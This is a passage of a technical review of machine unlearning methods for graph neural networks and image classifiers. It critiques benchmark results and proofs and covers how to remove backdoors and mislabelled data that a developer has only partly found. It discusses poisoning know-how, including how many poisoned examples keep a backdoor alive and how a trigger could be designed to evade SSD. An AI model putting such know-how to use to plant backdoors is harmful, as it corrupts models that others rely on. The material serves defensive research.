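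They also measured *logit distance*, the average distance between the two models' raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. On Cora this was 3.1 for MEGU, 3.6 for GIF, 17.1 for ETR and 18.0 for IDEA. So although IDEA predicts the same class as the retrained model for 92% of the nodes, it does so with very different confidence.

A third comparison, the distance between parameters, is not very informative. On Cora, the relative distance from the retrained model was 1.27 for MEGU, GIF and IDEA. Two unrelated parameter vectors of equal norm would have a relative distance of about 1.41, so differences between training runs seem to be much larger than any effect of the methods.

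### Time and memory

Published running times for unlearning often exclude preparation. Jain and colleagues point out that the usual figures for GIF and IDEA omit the search for affected neighbours, and that those for MEGU omit both this search and the transfer of the graph to the processor. The table gives the total time in seconds, including preparation.

| Graph | Retraining | MEGU | GIF | IDEA | GNNDelete | ETR |
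|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| CiteSeer | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 2.51 |
| Photo | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 2.02 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 1.70 | 2.50 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.24 | 1.84 |
| Roman-Empire | 1.77 | 2.28 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 2.68 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 9.90 | 20.49 | 4.79 | 5.31 | out of memory | 10.81 |
| Reddit | 96.73 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | 54.86 |

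GIF and IDEA are faster than retraining on every graph they can handle, but on Cora they save only about a quarter of a second. On ogbn-arxiv, MEGU takes twice as long as retraining. The timing breakdown lists nearly all of MEGU's time as preparation rather than as part of the update, which is odd for a method that trains the model.

ETR was faster than retraining only on Reddit, and by a factor of 1.8 instead of thousands. Preparation time explains only part of the difference between the two sets of measurements. Without it, ETR still took 0.91 seconds on Cora, compared with the 0.02 seconds that Yang and colleagues reported. Retraining was also over ten times faster in the benchmark than in their experiments, which left less time to save.

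Most methods failed on Reddit because they needed more than the graphics processor's 40 gigabytes of memory. GIF and IDEA compute gradients over the entire graph at once, and on ogbn-arxiv they needed about 8 gigabytes, compared with 1.3 for retraining. Processing the graph in batches would help, but their implementations don't do this. ETR does, and on Reddit it used 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 2.9 for retraining. Jain and colleagues write that only ETR uses no more memory than retraining, but in their figures this is true only on Reddit. On Cora, ETR used 106 megabytes and retraining used 39.

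They recommend MEGU, GIF or IDEA for small and medium graphs and ETR for large ones. A developer correcting a model has little reason to follow the recommendation for small graphs, where retraining takes at most ten seconds and involves no approximation. Unlearning would be more useful on graphs like the one with 1.6 billion edges in Yi and Wei's experiments, where retraining took almost two hours. None of these benchmarks shows that a method for nonlinear GNNs can handle a graph of that size.

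### Attacks that look for leftover information

Jain and colleagues used three attacks to check whether the deleted nodes still influenced the model. Each attack produces a score, where 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing.

The first is a membership inference attack. It measures how much the model's predictions for each node changed during unlearning, on the theory that they should change more for deleted training nodes than for test nodes. Besides GraphEraser and Projector, only GNNDelete deviated noticeably from 0.5. But a method that changed nothing would also score exactly 0.5, because every node's change would be zero, so a good score doesn't show that any unlearning took place.

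In the second attack, *unlearning inversion*, an attacker queries the unlearned model to try to reconstruct deleted edges. MEGU, GIF, IDEA and ETR scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on all graphs. GNNDelete scored between 0.78 and 0.95, so an attacker could identify many of the deleted edges. GNNDelete treats the nodes around a deletion differently from other nodes, which seems to make them identifiable.

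The third, the *noisy-labeler* attack, tests whether the model still makes confident predictions that reveal the deleted nodes' original classes. Nearly all methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52. GNNDelete was again the exception, with 0.81 on Amazon-Ratings.

### Deleting most of the training nodes

Jain and colleagues also increased the share of deleted training nodes on Cora from 10% to 80%. The retrained model's accuracy fell below 20%, while the accuracy of MEGU, GIF and IDEA barely changed. The three methods' fidelity kept falling and their logit distance kept rising. The researchers take this as a possible sign that the methods had not really forgotten the deleted nodes, but they still rate all three as passing on forgetting in their final summary.

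The problem with this comparison is that the retrained model did suspiciously badly. GCNs have reached about 81% accuracy on Cora with only 140 labelled papers. The benchmark's GCN reached 88%, so it probably had many more labels, and a fifth of them should have been enough for reasonable accuracy. Jain and colleagues say that Cora's most common topic is twice as common as the next. With seven topics, that topic must make up at least a quarter of the papers, so a model that always guessed it would be right about 25% of the time.

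The parameter distances also look more like the result of a failed training run than the normal effect of having less data. At 80% deletion, the relative distance between the retrained model and the others jumped from about 1.3 to 682 on Cora, and to at least 300 on all six graphs. It was almost identical for the three methods, which means that the retrained model's parameters were the ones that had changed so much, either shrinking almost to zero or becoming enormous.

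MEGU, GIF and IDEA may well have forgotten very little, but comparing them with a broken reference model can't establish that. They also match the original model's accuracy on Cora after smaller deletions, but this result is just as ambiguous, since deleting a tenth of the labels should hardly affect accuracy anyway.

*CUNO* (2026) studies the opposite failure, in which deleting a large share of the graph causes the unlearned model to collapse. Its method deletes nodes in a planned sequence instead of all at once, and concentrates the gradient on the nodes the model has not yet forgotten. According to the paper, this works best when some nodes are much harder to unlearn than others, and it prevents collapse at deletion rates up to 50%.

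### Which nodes are deleted, and what deletion means

Corrupted data are rarely a random sample, so the choice of nodes to delete matters. When Jain and colleagues deleted nodes from Cora, GIF's fidelity was 93% for random deletions but 89% for nodes with many links and for nodes from the second most common class. GNNDelete's fell from 79% for random deletions to 69% for nodes with many links. MEGU's stayed between 92% and 96% in all five deletion patterns.

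Fidelity also depends on the type of GNN. On Roman-Empire, GIF's fidelity was 57% with a GCN and 44% with GAT, and MEGU's was 86% with a GCN and 68% with GAT. In a separate test of certified methods, ScaleGUN's model agreed with the retrained one on only about 6% of the nodes in Amazon-Ratings and Roman-Empire, while Chien and colleagues' certified method agreed on more than 96% in both.

The benchmark also defines node deletion more narrowly than the term suggests. It removes deleted nodes and their labels from the training set but leaves their features and links in the graph. Deleting an unlabelled node on the path would therefore do nothing, and C would still distort its neighbours. The definition suits mislabelled nodes whose features and links are correct, but not nodes with false features or links.

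The experiments may not have followed the definition. Jain and colleagues explain the results for nodes with many links by saying that deleting these nodes removes hubs from message passing, which would not happen if the links stayed.

Separate experiments removed 10% of the edges or erased the features of 10% of the nodes. MEGU, GIF and IDEA again agreed closely with retraining on Cora and Photo, with fidelity between 94% and 98%. GNNDelete's fidelity on Photo was 27% after edge deletion and 36% after feature deletion.

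The benchmark deleted only ordinary nodes, edges and features from the original datasets. Its results therefore show how well each method imitates retraining after harmless data is deleted, but not whether the method would remove a backdoor or stop a model from confusing two classes. *Re-understanding Graph Unlearning through Memorization* (Ding, Wang and Liu, 2026) similarly argues that current evaluations overemphasize easy cases and can miss whether a model has really forgotten something.

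An earlier benchmark, OpenGU, appeared in January 2025. Jain and colleagues say it judges unlearning only by aggregate scores such as AUC, overlooks whether a method is faster than retraining, and assumes random deletions. This is a competitor's description. Jain and colleagues also ran OpenGU's code for the existing methods, so any fault in that code could affect both benchmarks.

Deleting data can harm graph models too. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that an attacker can plant nodes that do little noticeable damage during training but cause accuracy to fall sharply once the developer unlearns them.

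Kolipaka and colleagues found that existing graph unlearning methods failed to remove the effect of data an adversary had manipulated, even when the developer had identified every manipulated item.

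## Correcting a model when only some of the corrupted data is known

In most of the experiments described so far, the developer had a complete list of the corrupted examples, which she will rarely have in practice. If she carefully checks a random tenth of her training data, she'll find about a tenth of the corruption. Goel and colleagues use the term *corrective unlearning* for removing the harm done by corrupted data when the developer has identified only part of that data.

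Let the *manipulated set* $S_m$ be all the corrupted examples in the training data, found or not. The *discovery rate* is the share of them in the identified set $S_f$:

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

Let $\mathcal{D}_m$ be the affected domain, such as all images with the trigger. Two accuracies measure success:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} = P\big(\hat{y}(x) = y \mid x \in \mathcal{D}_m\big), \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{retain}} = P\big(\hat{y}(x) = y \mid x \notin \mathcal{D}_m\big)$$

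where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's prediction and $y$ the correct label. A good method raises the first at a low discovery rate without lowering the second. One can compare methods by how large $\alpha$ must be before the first accuracy reaches, say, 90% of what retraining on fully clean data would give.

The definition assumes that the identified examples are a random sample of the manipulated set. This holds if the developer inspects data at random, but it may not hold if the examples come from a tip-off about one website, which may reveal one trigger and miss another.

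### Why retraining is no longer the standard

When a person asks a company to delete her records, retraining without them is the ideal result, and its only fault is the cost. Goel and colleagues argue that this ideal fails for corrupted data. Their argument has three premises:

1. The developer finds only part of the corrupted data.
2. The part she misses stays in the data on which she retrains.
3. That remainder is enough to teach the new model the same harmful behaviour.

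If all three hold, fully retraining the model produces one with the same fault. So does a method that closely approximates retraining with less compute.

The first premise is realistic for random inspection, since finding 80% of the corruption would require checking 80% of the data by hand. It can fail when the corruption has a single known source, such as an annotator who misread the guidelines, because the developer can then recheck all of that annotator's labels. The second premise follows from the first unless she also throws out data she only suspects is corrupted, which is sensible when she has plenty of data.

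Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of corruption. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute the differences to *regularity*, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common.

**Random label errors** have low regularity. A network learns almost nothing about other frogs from a photograph of a frog labelled "truck", so it can fit the label only by memorising that photograph. If the developer finds half of the errors and retrains, the new model classifies those photographs correctly but still memorises the remaining errors. The harm barely spreads to new photographs, so the third premise is mostly false here.

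**Interclass confusion** is an intermediate case. Half the labels were wrong in the test with cats and dogs by Goel and colleagues, so the labels contained no information about which animal was which. If the developer deletes a share $\alpha$ of the wrong labels, the proportion of the remaining cats with the right label is

$$\frac{1}{2 - \alpha}$$

The share of correct labels is 53% at a discovery rate of 10%, 67% at 50% and 83% at 80%. This gradual increase fits the experiment, where retraining helped more as the discovery rate rose.

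Correcting the labels would be better than deleting the images. The proportion of correct labels would then be $(1 + \alpha)/2$, or 90% at a discovery rate of 80%. Goel and colleagues do not study relabelling because correct labels are often unavailable. But someone who can see that a photograph is wrongly labelled "cat" can usually also see that it shows a dog.

**Backdoors** have high regularity, and the third premise is largely true for them. Goel and colleagues added a trigger to 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set. Retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found about 80% of these images, so roughly 100 poisoned images among 49,600 could still keep the backdoor working.

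If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for documents in language models, and a backdoor needs about $T$ of them, retraining works only when

$$\alpha > 1 - \frac{T}{|S_m|}$$

With $T = 100$, the developer must find 80% of 500 poisoned images, 90% of 1,000 or 98% of 5,000. An attacker could then defeat a partial clean-up by planting more poison. The threshold surely varies with the trigger and the network, so these figures are a rough guide.

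Goel and colleagues did not test targeted poisoning. In the attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, each altered image pushes the model slightly in the same direction, so deleting half of those images would probably weaken the attack, though it might not stop it.

The argument for unlearning over retraining is therefore strong for backdoors and weak for scattered mistakes, and it applies only when some of the corrupted data is still unknown. In Schoepf's experiments, when the developer had found every poisoned image, retraining healed 99.99% of the poison, while the best unlearning method healed 94.5%.

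### What worked with a tenth of the poison

Goel and colleagues compared retraining with four methods that need less compute: fine-tuning the whole network on the remaining data, SCRUB, the bad teacher and Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD). They used a small network for CIFAR-10 and a larger one for CIFAR-100, corrupted 1% of the training data in most runs, and raised the discovery rate from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points.

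Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) was the only method tested that removed the backdoor when the developer had found 10% of the poisoned images. Fine-tuning and SCRUB both train on the remaining data, which still contains the undiscovered poisoned images. The Bad Teacher method performed poorly against both kinds of corruption.

But SSD did not correct interclass confusion at all, and it damaged the model. The table gives the change in accuracy outside the affected domain, in percentage points averaged over the discovery rates, and the average time per run.

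| Method | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, CIFAR-100 | Confusion, CIFAR-10 | Confusion, CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.44 | −0.01 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.79 | +0.31 | 10.5 |
| SCRUB | +0.69 | +0.09 | −3.27 | −0.06 | 16.9 |
| Bad teacher | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 | 33.2 |
| SSD | −8.94 | −3.25 | −1.63 | −5.43 | 1.8 |

A drop of 8.94 points from an accuracy of 90.5% is large. SSD's average loss of 5.68 points, given earlier, covers both image collections and three amounts of poison. SSD's speed is also less impressive than it looks, because its results depended heavily on two settings, and Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each result. Fifty separate runs at 1.8 minutes each would take 90 minutes, longer than retraining, although a developer could save time by computing the parameter importances only once.

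### Why SSD removes one kind of corruption and not the other

SSD shrinks parameters that matter much more to the identified examples than to the training set as a whole. Suppose a weight matters only to images with the trigger, and these make up 1% of the training set. Its average importance over the identified images is then about 100 times its average over the whole training set. The ratio is about the same whether the developer has found 50 poisoned images or all 500, because 50 are enough to estimate the average. The undiscovered images are such a small part of the training set that they do little to stop SSD from shrinking the weight.

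Interclass confusion gives SSD no separate set of parameters to target, because the network recognises cats and dogs with many parameters that it also needs for other animals. When half the labels in both classes are wrong, the network also hasn't learned a correct rule for telling them apart that SSD could uncover.

Goel and colleagues checked this by plotting the importance ratio of every parameter. A few parameters had ratios of around 800 for the backdoor, while the highest ratio for interclass confusion was below 200. This supports their explanation, although two histograms can't rule out others. It also suggests that an attacker could defeat SSD by designing a trigger whose effect is spread over many parameters. They recommend testing such adaptive attacks but didn't test any.

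Another weakness of SCRUB is that it doesn't indicate the right label. It did much better at low discovery rates on PCam, a collection of lymph-node scans with only two labels, cancer present or absent, because moving away from the wrong label always leads to the right one when there are only two.

### Finding the rest before retraining

A developer might argue that unlearning is unnecessary because she could train a detector on the corrupted examples she has found, use it to find the others, and then retrain the model on clean data.

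Goel and colleagues reply that this makes unlearning a statistical problem as well as a computational one. Whether a detector can work depends on the size of the identified set, the number of dimensions in the data, and the complexity of the rule separating corrupted examples from clean ones. They cite lower bounds from learning theory under which detection may be impossible when the set is small, the data has many dimensions, and the corruption is subtle. In their experiments at the 1% level, the developer has at most 500 poisoned images, each made up of 3,072 numbers.

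These bounds describe hard cases, but both corruptions in the experiments are easy to track down. The trigger whitens about three pixels in the same corner of every poisoned image. Anyone comparing 50 such images could notice the pattern and write a short program to find the rest. For interclass confusion, anyone looking at the identified images would soon see that the errors involve cats and dogs, and a few people could recheck all 10,000 cat and dog images. The reply is more convincing for triggers that nobody can see, such as a slight warping of the whole image.

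*Δ-Influence*, the 2024 paper that found raw influence scores often miss poisoned images, starts from a different kind of evidence. The developer needs as little as one test input that the model gets wrong because of the attack, perhaps from a user's complaint. The method then works backwards to the training data:

1. Estimate the influence of every training example $z$ on the model's behaviour on the affected input $x$.
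2. Transform the input into $g(x)$ in a way that breaks its connection with the poison, for instance by distorting the trigger.
3. Estimate the influences again and compute the change, $\Delta(z) = \text{Inf}(z; g(x)) - \text{Inf}(z; x)$.
4. Flag the training examples whose influence falls sharply, and retrain without them.

Comparing a training example's influence on $x$ and on $g(x)$ helps because an ordinary example that resembles $x$ also resembles $g(x)$, so its influence changes little. A poisoned example influences $x$ mainly through the trigger, so it loses most of that influence when the trigger stops working. The paper reports that its method achieved the best unlearning results among the methods it tested, across three attacks and three image datasets.

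This is the best answer so far to the claim that finding the rest of the corrupted data is hopeless. It doesn't contradict Goel and colleagues, who explicitly left evidence from observed failures out of their study. But it works only if the developer has observed a failure. Someone who plants a backdoor may not use it until they need it, while interclass confusion is easier to observe. The developer also has to retrain the model, which removes a backdoor only if she has found nearly all the poison. She could instead pass the flagged examples to a method that works even when some of the corrupted data hasn't been found.

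### Potion: knowing when to stop

Potion keeps SSD's basic idea but changes how it measures importance and chooses its settings. Schoepf suspected that bad estimates caused much of SSD's damage. If SSD wrongly estimates that a parameter has almost no importance to the training data as a whole, dividing by that estimate gives a huge ratio, and SSD shrinks a parameter the model needs. Potion instead measures how sensitive the length of the model's output vector is to each parameter, without squaring that length as an earlier version did, which produces fewer extreme values.

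Choosing how aggressively to shrink parameters is difficult because the obvious measurements are unreliable. Accuracy on the remaining training data falls when the method succeeds, since that data includes undiscovered poison with wrong labels. The share of identified poisoned images whose predictions change is also unreliable, because some predictions should stay the same. In CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the poisoned images actually belonged to class zero, the attacker's target.

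Goel and colleagues gave this share half the weight when they chose SSD's settings, which favored settings that damaged the model. The effect should be smaller with 100 classes, because only about one in a hundred poisoned images already belongs to the target class. SSD did lose less accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Potion's search works as follows:

1. Compute the importance of every parameter to the identified images and to the whole training set.
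2. Shrink the few parameters with the most extreme ratios.
3. Measure how often the model still gives the identified images the attacker's label.
4. If this is more than 20% of its starting value, return to the original parameters, shrink slightly more of them, and measure again.

The 20% threshold allows for the images that really are in class zero. If the threshold was below about 10%, the search had to break correct predictions to reach it, and if it was above 50%, the search could stop before the backdoor was gone. Adding this search alone to ordinary SSD raised the share of the poison healed from 83.4% to 87.5% and cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68 to 3.76 points. Adding the new importance measure as well raised the healed share to 93.7% and cut the loss to 1.41 points.

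These percentages are relative to a model retrained without any poison, and on the same scale the untreated model scored 18.2%. Potion also healed 68% when the developer had found a single poisoned image, although the results varied a lot between runs. On CIFAR-10 it took 11 seconds, including the search, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

Schoepf also tried other triggers on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, without changing the settings. The table gives the percentage healed, averaged over discovery rates from 10% to 100%. Imagenette has ten classes and ImageNet a thousand.

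| Trigger | Dataset | Untreated | Retraining | Potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Imagenette | 12.6 | 25.8 | 97.3 |
| Patch in a random corner | Imagenette | 56.3 | 65.4 | 97.7 |
| Faint wave over the image | Imagenette | 14.3 | 26.2 | 80.8 |
| Fixed patch | ImageNet | 11.0 | 39.8 | 70.8 |
| Patch in a random corner | ImageNet | 53.8 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| Faint wave over the image | ImageNet | 43.9 | 65.1 | 68.0 |

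The patch in a random corner looks easy to remove partly because the network had learned it badly. The wave is more worrying because it mixes with the whole image and because Potion did barely better than retraining on ImageNet. With only one poisoned image, no method removed the random-corner patch, since one example can't show that the patch moves.

Schoepf did not test swapped labels, arguing that such examples share no common link that a method could remove. That is reasonable for random errors. Confused classes do share a pattern, but a few parameters are unlikely to contain it.

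### REM: diverting the corruption into spare neurons

A developer who finds corrupted data may not know how regular the corruption is. Schoepf and colleagues therefore compared methods on a grid of discovery rates, from 10% to 100%, and levels of regularity, with random label swaps the lowest, interclass confusion in the middle and a backdoor the highest. Each run had 1,000 corrupted images.

Each existing method did well in only part of the grid. Potion removed backdoors but ruined the model when the labels were random, because it kept shrinking parameters to find a concentrated cause that didn't exist. Retraining handled random errors but failed on partly discovered backdoors. *Example-tied dropout*, a training method that gives each image its own small set of neurons for memorising and switches them off afterwards, removed random errors but left the backdoor, which the network had learned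 as a general rule.

Their own method, REM, accepts that training on the remaining data will teach the model the corruption again, and tries to control where in the network this happens:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. Train the original part to abandon the labels of the identified examples, until it gives them those labels less than 20% of the time. This uses a gentler form of gradient ascent whose push fades as the model moves away from its starting point.
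3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the identified examples with their wrong labels. Every example passes through the whole original part and through a fifth of the new neurons. The identified examples all share the same fifth, while every other example gets a random one.
4. During this training, keep pushing the original part away from the identified examples' labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to ten passes through the data, then delete the new neurons.

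The network can store the backdoor in the shared neurons. An undiscovered poisoned image is assigned a random fifth of the new neurons, which includes about a fifth of the shared ones. The network may then fit the image's wrong label most easily by using the rule already stored there. In one test with half the poison identified, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images. After five passes this fell to about 10%, while the network with the shared neurons switched on still followed the trigger.

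The table gives average percentages over the whole grid for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. "Healed" is accuracy on the corrupted training images, scored against their correct labels. The combined score multiplies this by accuracy on clean test images for each run. The last column gives the combined score for a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers.

| Method | Healed | Clean accuracy | Combined | Combined, transformer |
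|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 55.3 |
| Bad teacher | 46.2 | 90.2 | 41.6 | 52.4 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 | out of memory |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 | 51.0 |

REM did this with the same settings everywhere, in about 11% of the original training time. This is good evidence that one method can handle all three kinds of corruption, at least in small image classifiers.

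However, the networks in the table had only half the usual capacity, which makes it harder for them to memorise wrong labels. With a full-size ResNet-9, REM's combined score fell to 59.7, still well above the 40.4 for retraining.

The diversion into new neurons also seems to matter less than one would expect from REM's name. A version that replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data, while still pushing the original part of the model away from the wrong labels, scored 69.8. The fading form of gradient ascent alone scored 56.4. Most of REM's advantage over this simpler method therefore seems to come from repairing the model while still pushing it away from the wrong labels.

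Potion's poor score is uncertain too. In another set of runs, it scored 67.7 instead of 36.2. The only change the paper mentions is in how many of the new neurons each example uses, and Potion doesn't use those neurons. The score without any unlearning also rose, from 31.7 to 46.3, so something else about the models probably differed. REM still scored highest in those runs, at 76.4, but by a much smaller margin.

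### CUTS: correcting a model without its training data

Potion and REM both use the original training data. A developer may no longer have that data, or may have downloaded the model already trained. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani et al., 2025) proposes a method for this situation called CUTS. The developer has no identified set, but she must know or guess what kind of corruption occurred. She then makes a *proxy set* by collecting new images of a similar kind and corrupting them herself, for example by adding the suspected trigger.

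1. Fine-tune the corrupted model $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ briefly on the proxy set, which makes the fault worse. Call the result $\theta_{\text{proxy}}$.
2. Compute the change in the parameters, $\tau = \theta_{\text{proxy}} - \theta_{\text{mix}}$.
3. Move the original model the opposite way:

$$\theta_u = \theta_{\text{mix}} - c\,\tau$$

The idea comes from *task arithmetic*, the finding that adding or subtracting such differences can give a pretrained model a skill or partly remove one. CUTS treats the corruption as a skill to remove. In the ten-number example, training further on copies of the corrupted 11 would raise the fit above 2, so subtracting that change from the original fit lowers it towards the correct value of 1. How much of the change to subtract still has to be determined.

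For a backdoor, CUTS uses the smallest $c$ that reduces the attack's success rate on the proxy set to 1%. Wrong labels have no trigger to test, so Mozafari and colleagues choose the $c$ at which images with similar internal representations most often get the same predicted class. They add a penalty if the model stops predicting some classes, because a model that gave every image the same label would otherwise get a perfect score.

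CLIP, an image model pretrained on a large collection of captioned pictures, reached 76.2% accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. CUTS raised this to 95.5%, compared with 98.5% for an *oracle model* trained only on the clean examples. Across all the label-noise experiments with CLIP, CUTS closed an average of 69.4% of the gap to the oracle.

Results were much worse for networks trained from random weights. A ResNet-18 in the same situation improved only from 60.0% to 65.8%, while an oracle reached 87.4%. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that pretraining keeps the parameter directions for different tasks separate, so that subtracting one disturbs the others less. Their comparison of ResNets with and without pretraining supports this.

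For backdoors in CLIP, the score was clean accuracy multiplied by the share of triggered images that the model no longer assigned to the attacker's class. CUTS averaged 90.3%, Potion 54.5% and the oracle 94.5%. Fine-tuning on clean images scored zero, consistent with its earlier failures against triggers. The comparison disadvantages Potion, which normally measures importance against the full training set but here had only the proxy images. On CIFAR-10, Potion did well with 2% of the data poisoned but ruined the model at 10% and 20%.

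A more realistic test used Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. The developer doesn't know the pattern of these errors, so Mozafari and colleagues gave random labels to 1,000 proxy images. CUTS raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%. Fine-tuning on the same images with their uncorrupted labels raised it to 71.6%, so fine-tuning is probably the better choice for a developer who can label 1,000 images correctly.

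The developer needs the trigger to remove a backdoor with CUTS, but the trigger is what she is least likely to know. If she has found even a few poisoned images, she may be able to copy the trigger from them. Otherwise she has to guess, and subtracting the wrong corruption may leave the real one in place.

### Clean examples in the identified set

In all these experiments, every example identified as corrupted really is corrupted, but automatic detectors also flag clean examples. Goel and colleagues list these false positives as an open problem, and the tests of Potion and REM don't include any, but we can work out how they would probably affect some of the methods.

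Retraining should still work well if some clean images are mistakenly marked as corrupted, because losing a few hundred out of 50,000 hardly matters unless they are the only examples of something rare. SCRUB, however, would push the model away from correct predictions on those images, and only its training on the remaining data could repair the damage.

When SSD is used against a backdoor, its choice of parameters should also be fairly stable even if some of the identified images are clean. If half of them are, the importance ratio of a weight that serves only the trigger falls from about 100 to 50, which is still high enough to stand out. The clean images mostly rely on the same parameters as the rest of the data, so they cause SSD to select few parameters wrongly.

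Potion's stopping rule is more fragile. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the identified images are clean and the model classifies them correctly. Once the backdoor is gone, the model still agrees with the labels of all these images, and of the tenth of the poisoned images that really belong to class zero. The total agreement is

$$p + 0.1(1 - p) = 0.1 + 0.9p$$

This exceeds the 20% threshold whenever $p$ is above one ninth. Potion would then keep shrinking parameters after the backdoor was gone, until it broke enough correct predictions to reach the threshold. REM's removal step uses the same 20% rule, though its later training on all the data might repair some of the harm.

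The developer should therefore set her detector according to what she plans to do next. If she plans to retrain to remove a backdoor, she should flag even doubtful images, because missing a hundred corrupted images can make the retraining fail, while wrongly deleting a hundred clean ones does almost no harm. If she plans to use Potion, a short list that she has checked by hand is safer than a long one with many mistakes.

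## Correcting a graph neural network when only some of the corruption is known

Potion, REM and CUTS treat training examples as independent. In a graph, undiscovered corruption also distorts the averages that the network computes for nearby nodes. Kolipaka and colleagues designed Cognac for this situation. It needs the trained network, the corrupted graph and the identified set. The developer must know whether nodes or links are corrupted, but need not know what is wrong with them.

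Cognac separately repairs the distorted representations near the corruption and the weights that have learned wrong labels. The procedure is as follows.

1. Find the nodes whose outputs depend most on the identified nodes.
2. Train the network for a few steps to make the representations of these affected nodes less like those of the identified nodes and more like those of their other neighbours.
3. Take a step that raises the loss on the identified nodes' labels, then a step that lowers the loss on the remaining training labels. Repeat this pair a few times.
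4. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

If the corruption consists of false links, Cognac treats the nodes at both ends of each identified link as the identified nodes.

### Choosing the affected neighbours

In a network with $n$ layers, messages from a corrupted node reach only nodes within $n$ hops, but there can be many such nodes. To narrow the search, Cognac replaces the features $x$ of each node identified as corrupted with $1 - x$, which turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. It runs the network on the original and the inverted features, measures how much every other node's output changes, and keeps the few percent that change most.

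Take the path A–B–C–D–E, where the developer has identified C, and link three more nodes, G, H and I, to B. Every node twice takes the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. If C's only feature is 1, inverting it gives 0, and each node's output falls by C's share of it:

| A | B | D | E | G, H and I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 each |

If Cognac keeps two nodes, it chooses D and E. B is linked directly to C but averages six values, so C hardly affects it. E is two links from C, but it takes half its average from D, which takes a third of its own from C.

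Inverting the features is a crude test. Cora's 1,433 features record which words a paper contains, so inverting them turns a paper with 20 of those words into one with the other 1,413, unlike any real paper. The test also measures how much a node depends on C, not how much C's corruption has harmed it. If only C's label is wrong, the test inverts features that were correct.

Kolipaka and colleagues' method of choosing nodes still seems to help. Accuracy on the affected classes was about 5% higher than when they chose the same number of nodes at random from the neighbourhood. Choosing more nodes took longer without improving the result. On Cora, accuracy on the affected classes was 75.5% with their selection method and 48.7% with MEGU's. It would be odd for a method designed to find affected nodes to do so much worse than random choice, so the comparison with random choice is probably more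 informative.

### Pushing representations apart

Let $z_v$ be the representation of an affected node, $z_p$ that of one of its other neighbours, and $z_n$ that of an identified node. Cognac measures the similarity of two representations by their dot product, which is large when they point the same way. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{v,p,n} = -\log \sigma(z_v^\top z_p) - \log \sigma(-z_v^\top z_n), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

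The first term falls as the affected node becomes more similar to its neighbour, and the second falls as the affected node becomes less similar to the identified node. In the small graph, reducing both terms pulls D and E together and pushes both away from C.

Kolipaka and colleagues prefer the logarithms to the simpler objective of maximising the difference between the two similarities, because the logarithms concentrate training on pairs that are still on the wrong side. The slope of the first term is about 0.98 in magnitude when the similarity to the neighbour is $-4$, but only 0.02 when it is 4.

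Pushing D away from C makes sense if C has false features or links, but less sense if only C's label is wrong, because C and D may really belong to the same class and should then look alike. Tan and colleagues made a similar objection to GNNDelete. The "other neighbours" may also include corrupted nodes that the developer hasn't found, in which case Cognac pulls the affected nodes towards them.

### A theorem with a counterexample

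Kolipaka and colleagues state a theorem that gradient descent on this loss, with small enough steps, never reduces the difference between the two similarities. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the network's parameters and that the gradients of the similarities have length at most some constant $G$. A graph neural network's loss is not normally convex, so the theorem wouldn't apply to the networks in the experiments.

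It also appears to be false under its own assumptions. The proof ends with a lower bound on the change in the difference:

$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-a)\|\nabla a\|^2 + \sigma(b)\|\nabla b\|^2 - 2G^2\right]$$

where $a$ is the similarity to the neighbour, $b$ the similarity to the identified node and $\eta$ the step size. The first two terms always add up to less than $2G^2$, so the bound is always negative and can't rule out a decrease. Making the steps smaller doesn't help, since $\eta$ multiplies the whole expression.

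A model with one parameter $\theta$ gives a counterexample. Let $a = \theta$ and $b = 2\theta$, so the loss is the convex function $\log(1 + e^{-\theta}) + \log(1 + e^{2\theta})$. At $\theta = -2$ the similarities are $-2$ and $-4$, a difference of 2. Gradient descent moves $\theta$ to about $-0.42$, where the loss is lower but the difference is only 0.42.

A second theorem, that swapping labels brings the average representations of two classes closer together, also has a problem. Its formula for the size of the effect contains the factor $1 - 1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The formula therefore gives zero effect for a one-layer network, although the effect is supposed to be positive and wrong labels would confuse such a network too.

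These faults are in the guarantees, but the method may still work. In a test on Cora, the two similarities moved apart as the loss fell.

### Unlearning the labels

The other half of Cognac is gradient ascent on the identified nodes, alternating with ordinary training on the rest:

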